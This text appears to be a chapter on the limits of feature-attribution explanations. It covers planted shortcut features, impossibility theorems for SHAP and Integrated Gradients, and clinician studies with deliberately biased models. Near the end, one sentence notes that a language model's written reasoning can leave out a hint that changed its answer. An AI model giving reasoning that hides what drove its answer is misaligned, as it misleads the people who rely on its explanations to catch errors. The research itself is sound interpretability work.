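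A method can also score a precision of 0.5 and completely fail to explain the rule. With two planted words, it may rank one at the top and the other far down. In one of the LSTM tests on toxic comments, a reader would have had to go through an average of 26 words in the ranking to find both. Someone who saw only the first word would not learn that it mattered only in combination with the other.

These experiments show that an attribution method can work very well for a particular network and kind of shortcut, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which method will. Bastings and colleagues describe a real review for which one method ranked the word "eastwood" as most important and two others ranked it as least important.

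### Whether planted features are too crude

One objection to these experiments is that real shortcuts are rarely as obvious as an "MGH" tag on every image in one class. Planted features usually predict the label perfectly in the altered data, and researchers keep only models that depend heavily on them. Many of the features are also compact and look out of place. Each of these properties should make a feature easier to find. A real model might rely on faint scanner noise for some patients and on the lungs for others, and the noise would then show up less clearly in any explanation.

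The crudeness of the planted features therefore mostly makes the tests easier for explanation methods. A method that misses a feature that determines almost every answer is unlikely to detect one that is less visible and affects only some answers. Successes are weaker evidence than failures, because a map that finds a planted tag may miss a natural cue, and a high precision score for an invented word does not show that the method would detect a hospital's habits of phrasing.

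A tag pasted onto a photograph has unusually sharp edges, which gradient methods may highlight whether or not the model uses the tag. Experiments with such tags could therefore overestimate the rate of false alarms for features that blend into the picture, though real laterality markers also have sharp edges. Some natural shortcuts may also be easier for a person to recognise than planted ones. A map that highlights a chest drain or the angler holding a fish shows a familiar object, whereas a map that highlights the background gives little hint that the model is relying on a planted blur.

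Experiments with natural features, such as those in OSCAR, are the best answer to the objection. Achara and colleagues chose which real patients to include and added nothing to the images, so the cues were whatever differences between men and women the radiographs already contained. Their results suggest that attribution scores contain a trace of natural shortcuts, but detecting it required a balanced model, an attribute model and a recorded attribute. Zhou and colleagues instead propose using generative models to plant features that look as if they belong in the image.

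A planted feature, however realistic, tests only whether a method finds that feature. It cannot show that a clean-looking map rules out every other shortcut. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that an attribution score of zero does not, in general, mean that the model is insensitive to a feature.

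## Mathematical limits of feature attribution

The planted-feature experiments tested particular explanation methods, so a better method might still find what those methods missed. A proof can rule this out for every method that follows certain rules, including methods nobody has invented yet. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, gives such a proof for methods that follow two rules, completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, follow both.

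### Baselines, completeness and linearity

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that when people blame an event on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Attribution methods need a similar comparison. A network needs a value for every pixel, so the user can't simply remove features and has to choose a baseline, an input that represents their absence. For photographs, the baseline is often a black image, but it can also be a set of inputs that the method averages over, such as the COVID-negative radiographs that DeGrave and colleagues used.

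A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient, $x$, and its output for the baseline, $x'$:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_j(f,x)$ is the score of feature $j$. If a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of disease and gives the baseline 0.1, the scores must add up to 0.8. With a collection of baselines, $f(x')$ is the average output over the collection. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

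A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each:

$$\phi_j(af + bg,\, x) = a\,\phi_j(f, x) + b\,\phi_j(g, x)$$

For example, if a hospital averages the outputs of two models, the tag's score in the combined model should be the average of its scores in the two original models.

For Integrated Gradients, the path from the baseline to the patient's image is a straight line, and the score of pixel $i$ is

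$$\phi_i(f,x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients is complete because adding up the small changes in output along the path from the baseline to the input gives the total change. It is linear because the gradient of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their gradients. Each pixel's score is multiplied by the difference between its values in the image and the baseline, so a pixel with the same value in both scores zero, whatever the model does with it. With a black baseline, a completely black region of a radiograph therefore scores zero. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so this could hide a model's use of the air around a collapsed lung.

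SHAP divides the credit by a rule from game theory, and the resulting scores are called Shapley values. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. With $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as switching the features from their baseline values to the patient's values one at a time and averaging, over every possible order, the change in output when feature $j$ switches. In any order, the changes add up to the full difference between the baseline's output and the patient's, so the scores are complete, and they are linear because $v$ is.

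Both methods give a score of zero to a feature that the model ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this as a defining property of Shapley values, but notes that it holds only for the version of SHAP described here, which fills in missing features without regard to the others. A non-zero score for the tag, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the model responds to the tag for at least some inputs, but a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

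### A zero score for a feature that matters

Suppose a model detects two features, the tag and the lesion sign. It outputs 1 if both are present or both are absent, and 0 otherwise. The baseline has neither feature and the patient has both, so the model outputs 1 in both cases.

If the tag is added to the baseline first, the output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. If the lesion sign is added first, the output falls to 0, and adding the tag then raises it to 1, a change of +1. The tag's Shapley value is the mean of these changes, which is zero. The lesion sign's value is also zero, for the same reason. The scores satisfy completeness because they sum to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output, which are both 1. But deleting the tag from the patient's image would change the output from 1 to 0.

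*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this as a cancelling effect, in which a feature influences the decision but its contributions in different combinations of features cancel out. Using a different baseline can remove the cancellation.

| Baseline | Tag's score | Lesion sign's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Lesion sign only | 1 | 0 |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all four combinations | 0.25 | 0.25 |

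Every row uses the same model and patient. When the baseline contains only the lesion sign, it differs from the patient only in the tag, so by completeness the tag's score must equal the effect of deleting it. But only someone who already suspected the tag would choose that baseline.

Integrated Gradients can fail on simpler models. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. Suppose those numbers are a model's responses to the lesion sign and the tag, with values of 1 and 3 for the patient and 0 for the baseline. The lesion response is smaller along the whole straight path from the baseline to the patient, so Integrated Gradients gives the lesion sign a score of 1 and the tag a score of 0. Deleting the tag would still reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each feature. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity,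 and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective.

Shapley values can also assign importance to the wrong feature. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient is healthy from two features, the lesion sign and the tag. It gives 1 when both are absent, 0 when only the lesion sign is present, and 0.5 whenever the tag is present. Consider a patient with both features, compared with a baseline of neither. Adding the tag changes the output by −0.5 without the lesion sign and by +0.5 with it, so the tag's Shapley value is the mean, 0. Adding the lesion sign changes the output by −1 without the tag and by 0 with it, so its Shapley value is −0.5. Yet removing the lesion sign from this patient's data would leave the output at 0.5, while removing the tag would change it to 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that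 there are arbitrarily many models whose exact SHAP scores mislead in this way, with zero for the feature that determines the prediction and non-zero scores for others.

### One score, three behaviours

Users often read the sign of an attribution score as the direction of the feature's effect on the model's output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which used Shapley values to explain predicted risks, states that a positive attribution means the feature generally increases the output. This interpretation can be wrong even for a model with only one feature.

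Three hypothetical models each take a single input $t$, such as the brightness of a mark on the image. The value of $t$ is 1 for the patient and 0 for the baseline.

| Model | Output at $t=0$ | Output at $t=1$ | Score | Output at $t=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(2t, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $3t - 2t^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the difference between the two outputs, so the score is 1 for all three models. But if the mark becomes slightly brighter, the first model's output stays the same, the second's rises and the third's falls. No one could predict from the score alone which of these would happen.

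Sundararajan and colleagues used a curve like the first one to criticise plain gradients. They require that if the patient and the baseline differ in only one feature and get different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score. Every complete method meets this requirement, but plain gradients do not. The first model's gradient at the patient is zero because the output has levelled off, so a gradient map would give the mark a score of zero even though the mark raised the output from 0 to 1. Both criticisms are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while a complete score accounts for the full distance from the baseline.

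### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a test, much like a medical test. Someone wants to know whether a model has a certain behaviour near a patient, such as responding to small changes in a feature. She looks at the scores and answers yes or no. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the set of possible models that have the behaviour and $\mathcal{F}_0$ a set that do not. If $h$ is the probability that she answers yes after seeing the scores $\phi(f,x)$, then

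$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h\big(\phi(f,x)\big), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \Big[1 - h\big(\phi(f,x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over the set, so these are the rates of correct answers for the hardest model of each kind. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

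A person who ignored the scores and answered yes 70% of the time at random would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem means that nobody can guarantee a better combination by using the scores.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further off. Linear models do not meet this requirement. If $t$ contributes 1 to a linear model's output between the baseline and the patient, its slope must be 1 everywhere, so the score gives the effect of a small change. Neural networks easily meet the requirement because they can bend between the two points. The second assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the patient that the question concerns. If the baseline were almost identical to the patient, the difference in output between them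 would itself be the effect of a small change.

The proof constructs pairs of models like those in the table. It starts with one model that has the behaviour in question and one that doesn't, each written as a sum of curves, one per feature. For such models, a feature's score depends only on how far its curve rises or falls between the baseline and the patient. Redrawing the curves away from the patient can therefore make the two models' scores match without changing what either model does near the patient. The person then sees the same scores for both models and must answer yes with the same probability, $p$. Her sensitivity is at most $p$ and her specificity at most $1-p$, which gives the result.

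The two models have identical scores, so a clearer saliency map or a better-trained radiologist would not help distinguish them.

### Beyond the worst case

The theorem is about the hardest models in a class, which training may seldom produce, so it does not show how often attribution fails in practice. Bastings and colleagues found that a simple gradient method identified planted words almost perfectly in one kind of network, a result consistent with the theorem.

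Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a simple family of polynomial models. In at least 28.6% of cases, the score has the opposite sign to the change in the output, as in the third model in the table. The proof assumes that the baseline has mean zero. This result is weaker than the theorem, since random guessing would get the direction wrong half the time, but it shows that the failures also occur in models that were not built to produce them.

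They then tested trained models on eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing, and plain gradients did better in some of the tests. The plain gradients' results are not very surprising, because the tests concerned behaviour near a given input, which is close to what a gradient measures. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem's argument does not apply to them directly. But a gradient can be zero for a feature whose removal would change the model's output, as it is for the first model in the table.

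The theorem's definition of a spurious feature limits its reach more seriously. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the model's output is sensitive to the feature near the given input, not whether the feature is relevant to the task. That suits the brightness of an image, which can vary slightly, but a hospital tag is usually either present or absent. An auditor wants to know what would happen if the tag were removed, which may be a large change to the input.

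For some models, attribution answers that question exactly. If a model is purely additive, its output is a sum of separate curves, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and every score from Integrated Gradients or SHAP is

$$\phi_j(f,x) = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

This is how much the output would fall if feature $j$ returned to its baseline value and the others stayed the same. All three models in the table are additive, and removing the mark lowers each one's output by exactly 1. Their scores are misleading only if read as the effect of small changes.

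Users seldom know whether a model is additive. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that the Shapley framework implicitly assumes an additive structure, and that researchers rarely check its assumptions. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model was nearly additive, but doctors could inspect its curves directly and had little need for a separate attribution. Attribution would be more useful for a deep network that combines features in complicated ways, but the guarantee no longer holds for such a network.

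### Later theorems

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to other kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then use the explanation to narrow them down. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able to fit random labels than the original set.

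For a linear model, the output and gradient for one patient are enough to work out the whole model, so a gradient explanation is highly informative. If the model can have tiny, rapid ripples, the gradient for one patient may reflect only the ripple at that point and give no information about the overall slope. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope can change.

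SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space. A patient's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its output for inputs that exactly match hers on at least one feature. In a sufficiently deep decision tree, the outputs for other patients can change without affecting that average or the outputs for matching inputs, so SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. It is informative for shallow trees. The proof for deep trees assumes that features vary continuously, so that two patients almost never share an exact value. It doesn't cover yes-or-no features such as the tag, where many patients have the same value.

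SHAP is also uninformative in this sense for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged, even though it correctly recovers each feature's contribution. A score might answer the deletion question for one patient by showing exactly how much a temperature of 38.6°C raised their risk, but it would not show how a temperature of 38.7°C affects another patient's risk.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. An altered image that flips the answer shows what the model does at one other point. It would be informative with a proof that no smaller change could flip the answer, because that proof would establish the model's answer for a whole region around the patient's image. Günther and colleagues note that practical methods search for a nearby example and never provide such a proof.

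They conclude that one cannot deduce anything tangible from these explanations unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. That goes a little too far, because an exact, non-zero Shapley value does prove that the model responds to the tag somewhere. This rules out models that ignore the tag, which is useful to an auditor even though it may hardly affect how well the remaining models can fit random labels. However, the model could be responding to the tag only on inputs that never arise. If tags and lesions always appear together at a hospital, SHAP will still run the model on inputs with only one of them, and those outputs affect the scores.

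Günther and colleagues suggest asking developers for more than a single explanation. A locally stable gradient explanation, for example, comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how quickly the gradient can change within it. For the first model in the table, a user could learn from this that the output stays level until the brightness falls to half its current value. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods are suitable for meeting the EU AI Act's right to an explanation without such additions.

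Attribution also has limits when it is used for recourse, which means showing people what they could change to get a different decision, such as approval for a loan they were refused. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always provide recourse and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. For example, an applicant might be able to succeed by moving either up or down on some scale. The shortest way is down for someone just below the midpoint and up for someone just above it, so a small change in the input can reverse the advice. Offering both options would avoid the conflict, and the paper discusses explanations that contain several attributions.

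*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features. If the tag and the lesion sign nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on the tag and another an equally accurate model that relies on the lesion sign. A faithful ranking must place the tag above the lesion sign for the first model and below it for the second, so it cannot stay the same across training runs. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves such features unranked. A hospital that retrains its model therefore can't assume that the old model's explanation applies to the new one.

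A feature can also look spurious when it legitimately improves a model's predictions. Suppose the brightness of a suspicious spot depends on both the disease and the scanner's exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner depends only on exposure. A model might subtract the corner's brightness from the spot's to cancel the effect of exposure. This improves the prediction even though the corner's brightness has no statistical association with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give them importance. The scores are faithful to the model here, but a radiologist who saw the corner highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

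*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a more forgiving view of attribution. It traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline, and argues that a method fails when people use it to answer a question it was not designed for. This fits the examples above, where a score of zero or 1 correctly described the difference from the baseline. But the defence is only partial, because auditors usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed, and the designers of these methods have promoted them for debugging.

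### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it many times to find out. An auditor can learn whether the tag matters for a patient by running the model on the image with and without it. She can learn about small changes in brightness by trying many slightly brighter and darker copies. The theorem does not limit this approach because she observes the model's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from scores.

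Testing one suspected feature takes little compute. Comparing 500 images with and without a tag takes 1,000 model runs, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. The test's result is also easy to interpret. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers between radiographs, they could state how much each swap changed the predicted odds of COVID-19.

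Testing features one at a time can still miss a shortcut. Suppose a model predicts "sick" if an image has either the tag or a certain style of lettering, and a patient's image has both. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction because the other is enough to produce it, so an auditor would find the shortcut through direct tests only by deleting both together. With a baseline that has neither feature, the Shapley value of each is 0.5, so in this case attribution is better than single deletions at revealing the shortcut.

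Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a brute-force approach needs about 20,000 evaluations for 10 features, and that this number grows exponentially as features are added. If each additional feature doubled it, 20 features would need about 20 million evaluations. A radiograph reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one, so an auditor has to group pixels into a few candidate features, such as markers, borders and tubes.

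She also has to think of the right candidates. Testing markers will never reveal that a model relies on image sharpness. Existing data can help to shorten the list of candidates, and *UNMASK* uses it this way for text classifiers. Before editing any text, it looks at examples that contain a cue but whose true label differs from the cue's usual label. If the model predicts the usual label much more often for these examples than for texts without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue directly. At the first hospital in the scanner example, this would mean comparing the 25 healthy patients with tags to the 475 healthy patients without them. The tag rule classifies all of the 25 as sick and none of the 475. The screen works only if such exceptions exist and someone has recorded which images carry a tag.

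## Studies of people using explanations

An auditor can run a model with and without the tag, but a doctor on a ward usually sees only the model's answer and perhaps an explanation. When the model relies on the tag, the explanation protects her patients only if she notices that something is wrong and stops following the answer. That depends on her as well as on the explanation, so researchers have to test explanations on people.

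These studies measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how willing people are to rely on a system, usually measured by asking them. Accuracy with a sound model is how often people reach the right diagnosis with help from a model that works well. Detection is whether people notice that a model is faulty, for example because it uses a spurious feature.

Suppose the first hospital in the scanner example gives its doctors saliency maps that highlight the tag. The doctors might like the maps, report more trust, and follow the model more often. Their accuracy could then rise, because the tag rule is right for 95% of that hospital's patients. Researchers who measured only trust and accuracy would judge the maps a success, even if no doctor had noticed the tag. Following the model more often would do great harm at the second hospital, where the tag rule is right half the time.

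*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the system's advice was correct, so it could not measure whether explanations help people detect wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different consequences. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. The same persuasion would increase over-reliance, which is following a system when it is wrong.

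### A trial with deliberately biased models

The best evidence on detection in medicine comes from a randomised trial published in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The trial tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, the clinician judged the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

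The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. For the next six, they also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diagnoses. A standard model produced the scores for three of these cases, and a biased model produced them for the other three. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

The trial's registry entry, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for COPD if the radiograph had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard. The clinicians did not know which kind of model they were using.

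The explanations were heatmaps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that colours the regions of an image that most affect the score. A heatmap appeared whenever a score was above 50. Every bias produced high scores, so the clinicians in the explanation group should have been shown a heatmap each time a bias affected the score.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
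|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded). The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

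The average also understates the harm for the affected diagnosis, because the bias applied to only one of the three judgements about each patient. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the biased one must have fallen by about 34 points. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers attributed the loss mainly to lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, as one would expect from models that overstated the risk.

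With the standard model, the gain was 1.5 points larger for clinicians who saw heatmaps. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped.

Clinicians who saw only scores gained 2.9 points with the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one. If a hospital's predictions came partly from each model, its clinicians would do worse than without AI once the biased model supplied more than about 20% of the predictions (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). These results are a problem for laws that rely on human oversight to catch a system's errors.

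### Why the warnings did not work

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The team expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the model's scores, and was surprised when they did not.

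In the JAMA trial, the saliency maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, and people relied on the model anyway. The failure in the planted-feature experiments was different, because there the maps barely showed a blur that the model used.

To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to look at it, know what the colours mean and recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant to pneumonia. She then has to conclude that the score is unfounded and rely on her own judgement. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which can't show which of these steps failed. Some clinicians may have thought a heatmap odd and still let a high score influence them.

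*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) explains how heatmaps also make users prone to confirmation bias. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model used that feature. If the region also contains a ruler or a surgical skin mark, she can't tell which of these the model used. Similarly, a clinician who sees the ribs highlighted might look for a sign of pneumonia in the lung behind them, and sometimes find one.

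Even a completely faithful explanation might not solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study in which people used simple linear models that predicted house prices. The participants could see the coefficients, which fully describe how a linear model works, but still had trouble catching the models' mistakes.

The trial has limits. It was an online survey, and the clinicians had a median age of 34, younger than average for the profession. They were treating clinicians rather than radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. Each clinician saw only three cases with a biased model, whereas someone who used the model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in every patient over 80. On the other hand, a clinician on a busy ward would have less time to study a heatmap than someone filling in a survey.

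### Telling people what to look for

The clinicians in the JAMA trial had to notice the bias without a hint about what it might be. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such a hint helps. Of their 200 participants, about half had trained a machine learning model, and 74% had interacted with one. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted feature. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious features.

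The explanations were SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or rankings of influential training images. In a control condition, people saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, untold group | Normal model, told group | Spurious model, untold group | Spurious model, told group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
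| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the spurious model only when they had been told about the possible spurious features and had TCAV scores. In every other condition with an explanation, including TCAV scores for people who hadn't been told, the model's median rating fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the spurious features. That may be slightly too harsh. In this group, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two the same, so the explanations may have conveyed some information about the fault. The rankings of influential images were less useful because they also lowered the normal model's rating.

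However, a one-point difference is weak evidence. In the told group, people without explanations gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal model a 3, although the normal model should have scored higher. They had no explanation that could have misled them, so the result must be due to chance or some other difference between the models.

TCAV probably worked best for the told group because someone who has just heard that tags are a problem can look up the score for "tag". This also limits the result's practical use, since a hospital that knows enough to warn its staff about tags could run a direct test instead.

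### Learning to predict a model

People can do better when their only job is to work out how a model behaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and trained them to predict a model's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw an attribution map with each of the five images, but nobody saw one during the test, so they had to learn a rule that worked on new images.

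The researchers scored each method by comparing the groups:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{guess matches the model, after training with maps})}{P(\text{guess matches the model, after training without maps})}$$

A score above 1 means that the maps helped. The scores below summarise all three sessions.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
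| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by a spurious feature, the background (such as snow or grass), rather than by the animal. After one session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen no maps. The maps also helped with leaves, which non-experts find hard to classify, but not with a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

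Colin and colleagues used the uninformative maps, which did not depend on the model, to check whether any map would improve people's guesses just by making them pay more attention. With these maps, the guesses became slightly worse on two of the three tasks, and Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. They also found that the usual computed measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

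The husky result is good evidence that people can learn about a shortcut from maps they did not make themselves, but the conditions were favourable. Participants did not have to identify the animals themselves, the background was easy to see, and everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. They also had to predict the model's answers, not decide whether its rule was acceptable. Colin and colleagues describe another experiment, with artificial images, in which people had to identify the features that biased a model. Neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped them.

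### Gains with sound models

Several studies have measured whether explanations give specialists anything beyond a reasonably good model's predictions. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that they did in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnoses. In a second phase, they also saw explanations that named the features behind each diagnosis and marked where they were.

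Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. With 16 images, the gain corresponds to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

Some of the gain may have come from seeing each mole a second time, because the dermatologists diagnosed the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second. Colin and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for this design and avoided it by giving different conditions to different people.

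The eye tracker also showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental effort. If disagreeing takes more effort, a tired doctor may be more likely to accept a wrong answer from the system, though the study does not test this directly.

The 2024 study from the same research group reported that similar explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system compared with AI alone, but it did not report a similar gain in accuracy. Trust can therefore rise without a clear improvement in diagnosis, so a survey of doctors' opinions cannot replace a test of their decisions.

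The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that separated the effect of an AI's predictions from that of its explanations. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three successive conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the explanations with a 6-point gain, when 5.2 points of it came from the predictions.

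Such gains may also disappear in practice. The review includes one real-time deployment in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanations in words

A written explanation avoids some of the difficulties of a heatmap because a doctor can compare the stated reasons with what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, working from a short description and at least one scan per case, and wrote the answers in their own words.

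A control group worked without AI. The other groups had help from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis. Neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy over the control group.

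Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. If every radiologist got that extra case right because GPT-4 did, that would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

When the model was wrong, the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% with a single diagnosis, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. The reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. With the list of five, they matched the model's first choice much more often, in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. These rates come from only four to seven wrong answers in each format, and a radiologist could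 have made the same mistake without the model's help.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the model's better answers in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, the results still favoured step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second analysis excludes cases where the model's help made the most difference.

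The trial shows that written reasoning can accompany better decisions, but nobody had planted a spurious feature, so the model made only its ordinary mistakes. A radiologist reading the model's reasons might notice a false statement about a scan, but she could not tell from them that a hint had changed the answer if they left the hint out, as happened in the experiments on language models.

### How few studies test for faulty models

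Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published by November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. The table shows how many of them measured each outcome explicitly, for example with a questionnaire or a comparison of accuracy.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
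| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
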